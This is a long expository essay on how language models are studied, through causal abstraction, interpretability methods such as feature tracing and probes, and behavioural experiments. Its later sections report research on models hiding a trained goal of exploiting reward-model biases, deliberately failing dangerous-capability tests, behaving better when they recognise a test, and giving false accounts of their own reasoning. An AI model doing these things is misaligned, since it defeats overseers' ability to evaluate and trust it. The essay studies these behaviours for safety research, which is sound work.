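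In trained networks, an intermediate step is usually spread over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) addresses this with distributed alignment search. The method re-describes the activations in new coordinates (for two neurons, these might be their sum and their difference), swaps the values of one or more coordinates between two runs, and translates the result back into activations. A training procedure looks for coordinates in which the swaps have the effects expected if the network implements the algorithm being tested. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps that give the right result. According to Geiger and colleagues, rotating the coordinates was enough to find the natural algorithm in the network that compares pairs.

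### Any algorithm in any network

A rotation is a very simple translation, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires translations to be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we allow every reversible translation, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that satisfies five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
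2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

In outline, the proof starts from the second assumption, which implies that the network's input can be recovered from its activations. A sufficiently complicated translation can therefore compute the value the algorithm's variable would have for that input and write it into a separate coordinate. After a swap, the translation has to turn the new combination back into activations. By the third assumption, some activations lead to the answer the algorithm requires, and the translation maps the new combination to some of those. The network need not have computed the variable, because the translation computes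 it.

The theorem doesn't apply to networks A and B, which both violate the second assumption. B's hidden units are both 0 whether the inputs are 0, 0 or 1, 1, so no translation could recover "x1 and x2" from them. But trained networks rarely produce identical activations for different inputs, and Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers before training, if one ignores rounding.

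They also trained such translations, including for Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do indirect object identification. The algorithm for this task checks which of the two names the sentence repeats and answers with the other. When the translation was an eight-layer neural network, the interchange intervention accuracy was at or near 100%, even though these models break the fifth assumption.

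Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised a simpler version of the problem. They argued that on a naive account of computation, practically every object carries out every computation. Suppose a program goes through the states P, Q, P. A stone warming in the sun also goes through three states, and if we call the first and third "P" and the second "Q", the stone runs the program on this account.

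David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the stone lacks the right causal structure. A real computer has parts that correspond to the parts of the program, and it would have behaved differently if one of them had been in a different state. This answers the stone argument well, since we can't tell from the stone what would have happened if the program had started in Q. But causal abstraction already includes Chalmers's requirement, and the theorem still holds. Geiger and colleagues consider the theorem an even stronger argument of the same kind. It is weaker in one respect, since the network in the theorem must already give the right answers, whereas Putnam's stone doesn't have to do anything useful.

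### Generalisation and simplicity

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm if a translation gives us complete control over the network in terms of that algorithm. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. We want explanations that let us predict what a system will do with inputs we haven't tried, or after further training. A translation unrelated to how the network works will rarely help with this.

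Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces. If she uses the natural algorithm, she should also manage pairs of arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, we have to revise our explanation, however well it fitted the earlier results. They also expect simple algorithms to predict better, because learning seems to favour compact solutions. They cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and others, in which variables found with linear translations helped predict whether language models would cope with changed versions of a task, such as one with prices in another currency.

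This reply works well for the models with random weights. We can reject the explanation there without new inputs, because the algorithm predicts that the model will name the right person, and without any intervention it doesn't. Simplicity also supports the right conclusion. As training went on, Sutter and colleagues could find the algorithm with simpler and simpler translations, and a linear one came close only at the end.

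But tests of generalisation need examples that, like the arrows, differ in kind from those used to train the translation. Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on new examples of the same kind, and the random models still reached 100%. Geiger and colleagues also emphasise that some translations were too hard to learn in practice. Accuracy did stay near 50% for one algorithm, but further experiments suggested that the translation had merely been too small, so we can't rely on bad explanations being hard to find.

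Simplicity doesn't single out one explanation either. Méloux and colleagues report that it failed to do so in their small networks, and they doubt that we should reject an explanation for involving one more neuron than its rival. Their networks are an unfair test of the reply from generalisation, because exclusive-or has only four inputs, which leaves no new ones to generalise to. Networks also seem to represent some things in ways that no linear translation can capture. Sutter and colleagues conclude that we have no principled way to decide how complicated a translation we should allow.

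*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that a false match is possible even under the obvious compromise of allowing only linear translations. This happens when one direction in a network distinguishes some inputs from others and a second, unrelated direction changes the output. A linear translation can join the two, so that a difference along the first causes a change along the second. The researchers call the result a parasite feature. Distributed alignment search found such features in language models on a grammatical agreement task and on two-digit addition.

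Suppose a network adds 23 and 14 by an unknown method. We propose that it checks whether the first number is at least 50, sets 50 aside if so, and adds it back at the end. The network doesn't do this, but its activations along one direction happen to differ between numbers above and below 50, and pushing them along another direction raises the answer by 50. If we combine the two directions and copy the value along the combined direction from a sum that starts with 61, the answer changes from 37 to 87, as it would under our algorithm. The algorithm is also simple, gives the right answer to every ordinary sum, and may well work for all two-digit numbers.

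Such matches still give us a reliable way of changing the answer, which is enough for some purposes. To find out whether the network uses the step when nobody interferes, we could erase from its activations the information about whether a number is above or below 50, then check whether its sums go wrong. If they stay right, the network either has another copy of that information or was already adding in some other way.

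## What can be learned about a language model from its behaviour alone

Most researchers cannot erase anything from the activations of the best-known language models, because the companies that own the models do not publish the weights. These researchers can only enter text and read the output. The counterpart of Bandura's claim would be that experiments on behaviour are enough to establish what a model believes, what it is aiming at and how it reasons, provided that no conclusion requires something the network could not compute.

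Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Psychology*, recommend studying language models through their behaviour. An ordinary benchmark counts right answers so that people can compare models, whereas a psychological experiment sets up a situation in which a model with a certain ability should answer differently from one without it. Hagendorff and colleagues add that users ultimately care about behaviour, and that these methods suit very large models as well as small ones.

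### Ciphers, popcorn and yoked copies

In 2023 Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages written in a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Hello" becomes "Uryyb". Decoding takes the same steps for every message, so a system that simply followed the rule would do equally well on all of them. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

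McCoy and his colleagues had expected a gap in performance between likely and unlikely answers, because language models learn by predicting the next word of ordinary text. Their explanation implies that a model will also do worse on other tasks when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text, and they found this in several. In 2024 they reported that OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did much better but still had more trouble with unlikely answers. The gap should also shrink if the training text contains many more unlikely sentences, and if it doesn't, we would have to look for another explanation.

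Some regularities in a model's behaviour fail on the first new case. In a standard test of whether children understand false beliefs, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and the child has to say what someone who has not looked inside will think it contains. Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5 could solve such problems. Tomer Ullman then made the bag transparent, and the model still answered that the person looking at it would believe it held chocolate. Later models have done better on these tests. But "GPT-3.5 works out what people believe" was a poor explanation of the original answers, since it wrongly predicted that the model would also get the transparent bag right.

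Researchers can also intervene by training a model, and control such experiments more tightly than most experiments on people. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) describes a game in which a model chooses A or B on each of two turns. One copy of the model receives rewards that depend on its choices. A second, "yoked" copy receives the same rewards in the same order, whatever it chooses. Both copies then learn a new game with new symbols. The experimenters measure learning directly from the probability each copy gives to the four possible sequences of two choices, rather than estimating it from a sample of answers. Any difference in how fast the copies learn cannot be due to the number or order of rewards. The paper concludes that earlier control affects later learning. Bandura's experiment with rushed arithmetic used similar matching, but he had to compare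 different people, whereas two copies of a model can start with identical weights.

A model's training data may include a published test, so Hagendorff and colleagues advise researchers to change its wording, characters and order of events. Small changes in a prompt can also change the model's answer. Ten wordings, five models, three settings for randomness and ten random seeds make 1,500 versions of one experiment, and *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) criticises papers for typically reporting only one. It recommends that researchers commit to a plan in advance, as many psychologists now do.

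### Block's conversation machine

Ned Block argued in 1981 that a system could pass every such test and still have no intelligence at all. He imagined a machine whose programmers have listed every sensible conversation that lasts an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. For that hour the machine behaves as an intelligent person would, but it only looks up its replies. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

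Nobody could build Block's lookup machine. If the judge had only a thousand sensible things to say at each of 20 turns, the list would need 10^60 entries, and the earth contains roughly 10^50 atoms. This does not refute Block's argument, which is about what intelligence is and needs only a possible case. In practice, though, because no real system could store such a list, a long and sensible conversation about unexpected subjects remains good evidence that a system is doing something cleverer than looking up whole conversations.

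There are only 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99, so a large language model could easily have memorised a table of all the sums. If it gives 95 as the sum of 36 and 59, we can't tell from the answer whether it calculated it or recalled it.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute for the model in which 30 million features, each active only occasionally, replace the neurons. They then traced which features increased the activity of which others when the model completed "36+59=".

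Researchers found that the model added 36 and 59 along two paths. One worked with approximate sizes. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other dealt with the last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 led to "the sum ends in 5". Of the numbers that end in 5, the closest to 92 is 95. So the model combined a memorised table of single-digit sums with a rough estimate.

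The same last-digit feature was active in texts that contain no sums. One was a list of scientific references that included volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the model has to add 36 to 1959 to predict that volume 36 appeared in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This change is much better evidence of what the feature does than a list of the sums that activate it.

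They also asked the model how it had got 95. It said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The tracing method showed the same two paths as before and no carrying. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the two differ because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

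The experiment has several limits. The stand-in reproduces the model imperfectly, and it copies the model's way of moving information between words without explaining it. The model might have a carrying mechanism that the stand-in missed. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published the successes. The question was also ambiguous, because "how did you get that?" can be a request for a method the listener could follow.

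Even if we accept the result, it is an objection only to asking models about themselves, which is one way of studying behaviour among others. Psychologists have long distrusted self-reports in people too. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found a similar gap between how language models describe their own personalities and how they behave.

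Researchers can show that a model's explanation of its own answer is false without looking inside the model. Miles Turpin and colleagues did so in 2023 by giving models a few solved multiple-choice problems in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on the next problem, even when it was wrong, and their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. A psychologist might even have discovered from a model's mistakes that it adds by two paths, one for the last digit and one for a rough estimate of the sum. Someone who forgets to carry when adding 36 and 59 gets 85, and would hardly ever get 105, whereas a system with these two paths could get either. But this method works only if the model makes enough mistakes, and it would not show which features inside the model perform the addition.

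### Mice without cheese

The behavioural tests discussed so far try to discover facts about the model's internals. For goals, there may be no such facts to discover. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that behavioural and mechanistic tests both face problems that arise before any data are collected.

Matt MacDermott and colleagues define goals in terms of behaviour. A mouse in a maze has the goal of reaching the cheese to the extent that we can predict its moves by assuming it is trying to reach the cheese as efficiently as possible. But if the maze has no cheese, every route is equally good, and a mouse that wants cheese looks the same as one that wanders at random. The definition also doesn't clearly separate what a system wants from what it can do. Tom Everitt and colleagues partly address this by first measuring a model's abilities and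 then comparing its performance with the best those abilities allow.

It is harder to say exactly what the goal is. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or an end to its hunger, and all four predict the same path. We can separate some of these with further experiments, such as putting a yellow sponge in the maze. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that we can always describe a goal more finely than we have tested. But the same is true of most scientific claims, and it doesn't follow that the difference between wanting cheese and wanting water depends on who is interpreting the mouse's behaviour.

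Their objections to looking inside are familiar from the dispute about brains. Two systems, such as two networks with identical behaviour, could pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, and what makes something the goal may lie partly in the environment. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained a further classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

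This is weak evidence that goals can't be detected in a network's internals. Sorting points into two groups is a goal only in a minimal sense. The raw list of weights is also an unpromising place to look, since swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the list but not what the network does. Running each network on examples from both tasks would probably have shown which task it had learned. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that their choice of classifier may explain the result, though they think the deeper reason is that goals are multiply realisable.

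They conclude that measuring a system's goals shows how well a way of modelling the system fits it, and they recommend watching AI agents in realistic simulations instead. This is also a behavioural method, so their argument counts more against measuring goals with a single number than against studying behaviour.

### Dennett's stance and Chalmers's log

Rajcic and Søgaard connect their view with that of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. We can use physics. We can rely on the system's design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. Or we can take the *intentional stance*, which means assuming that the system has certain beliefs and desires and working out what it would be rational to do given them. Dennett held that a system has beliefs if this third method predicts its behaviour reliably and in many situations.

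Dennett's best-known example is a programmer's remark that a chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". No such sentence appeared in the program's code or memory, but the remark was still true in the sense that mattered to an opponent. Neuroscientists have found something comparable in mice, where some cells track how far an animal has got towards a goal, whatever the goal is. Dennett argued in 1991 that such patterns in behaviour are real, because a person who ignores them makes worse predictions. One can therefore agree with Rajcic and Søgaard that a goal need not be stored anywhere and still hold that some claims about goals are objectively better than others.

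Block's machine is the difficult case for Dennett, because the intentional stance would predict its behaviour as well as it predicts a person's. Dennett's followers must either accept that the machine has beliefs or add a condition about how a believer works inside.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, starts from a system's internals and proposes a "thought log" that would list its attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. He argues that a list of active concepts is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" would both be active whether the system was representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A complete sentence is not enough either, because the system could hold it as a goal, a belief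 or a mere supposition.

To write such a log, we need to know what makes an internal state a belief that something is the case. Chalmers notes that most theories rely on two principles. The first is that a state represents cats if it carries information about cats, for example by becoming active when cats are present. The second is that a state represents cats if the system uses it to produce behaviour directed at cats. He thinks the first works well for perception but badly for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that the second often leaves several interpretations open. We would also need some facts about the environment. Without them, we could identify only the narrow content that Oscar shares with his counterpart on Twin Earth.

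Existing methods produce only parts of a log. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and could tell from its activations which squares held black pieces. When they changed the activations as if a piece had changed colour, the network's moves suited the altered board. This satisfies both principles. But to train their probes, the researchers had to know the true position and decide in advance which propositions to look for. Chalmers adds that it isn't obvious how to extend the method from beliefs to goals.

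Internal evidence would be most valuable for telling beliefs from goals. Suppose a model fails a test of whether it knows how to make a dangerous chemical. It may have tried to pass without knowing the answer, or it may have known the answer and failed on purpose. Its behaviour fits both explanations. If researchers could decode the right answer from its activations, that would be evidence that it failed on purpose, although the model might contain the information without being able to use it.

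### Putting the two kinds of evidence together

Williams and colleagues think the contrast between behavioural and mechanistic research is misleading. Behaviour shows which facts need explaining, and errors and odd cases rule out some mechanisms. For instance, any account of how GPT-4 decodes ciphers must reproduce the gap in its accuracy between likely and unlikely messages. *The Personality Illusion* calls for combining the two kinds of research, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats behavioural studies as a complementary route to understanding.

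In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude to exploit the supposed biases of the programs that score its answers, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. Anthropic reports that the model tended not to reveal this goal when asked, but that researchers found features for it inside the model. Four teams who did not know the goal tried to discover it. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal it. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. This shows that more access helped, but not that the autoencoders were necessary.

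Behavioural tests are also less reliable if a model can recognise them. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its responses often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the activation directions associated with this recognition, the model behaved somewhat worse in some of the tests. Someone who had seen only the original responses would have overestimated how well it behaves.

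Some researchers now want to judge work on a model's internals mainly by results of this kind. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for such a "pragmatic" approach in December 2025. Because it is hard to know whether a convincing explanation of a network is right, they want researchers to choose a task with a measurable outcome and try the simplest methods first, including just asking the model. Their own experience had encouraged this view. Earlier that year, they found that a plain linear probe detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did.

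This is a good test of whether a method is worth using, but a poor test of whether its explanations are true. For example, even a partly random dictionary was good enough for editing facts. Some true explanations also have little immediate use. Nobody needs a language model to add 36 and 59, but studying how it does so gives us a reason to distrust what models say about their own reasoning.

Testing a method on models with planted goals is most valuable for interpreting later searches that find nothing, because it shows how much those results should reassure us. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that our method never raises a false alarm. If the method finds three-quarters of planted goals, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability to about 3%. If it finds only a fifth, the probability is still about 8%. Lindsey and colleagues say that their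 present methods would justify only a very modest reduction. Both figures assume that planted goals are as hard to find as those that arise in ordinary training, which nobody has yet shown.
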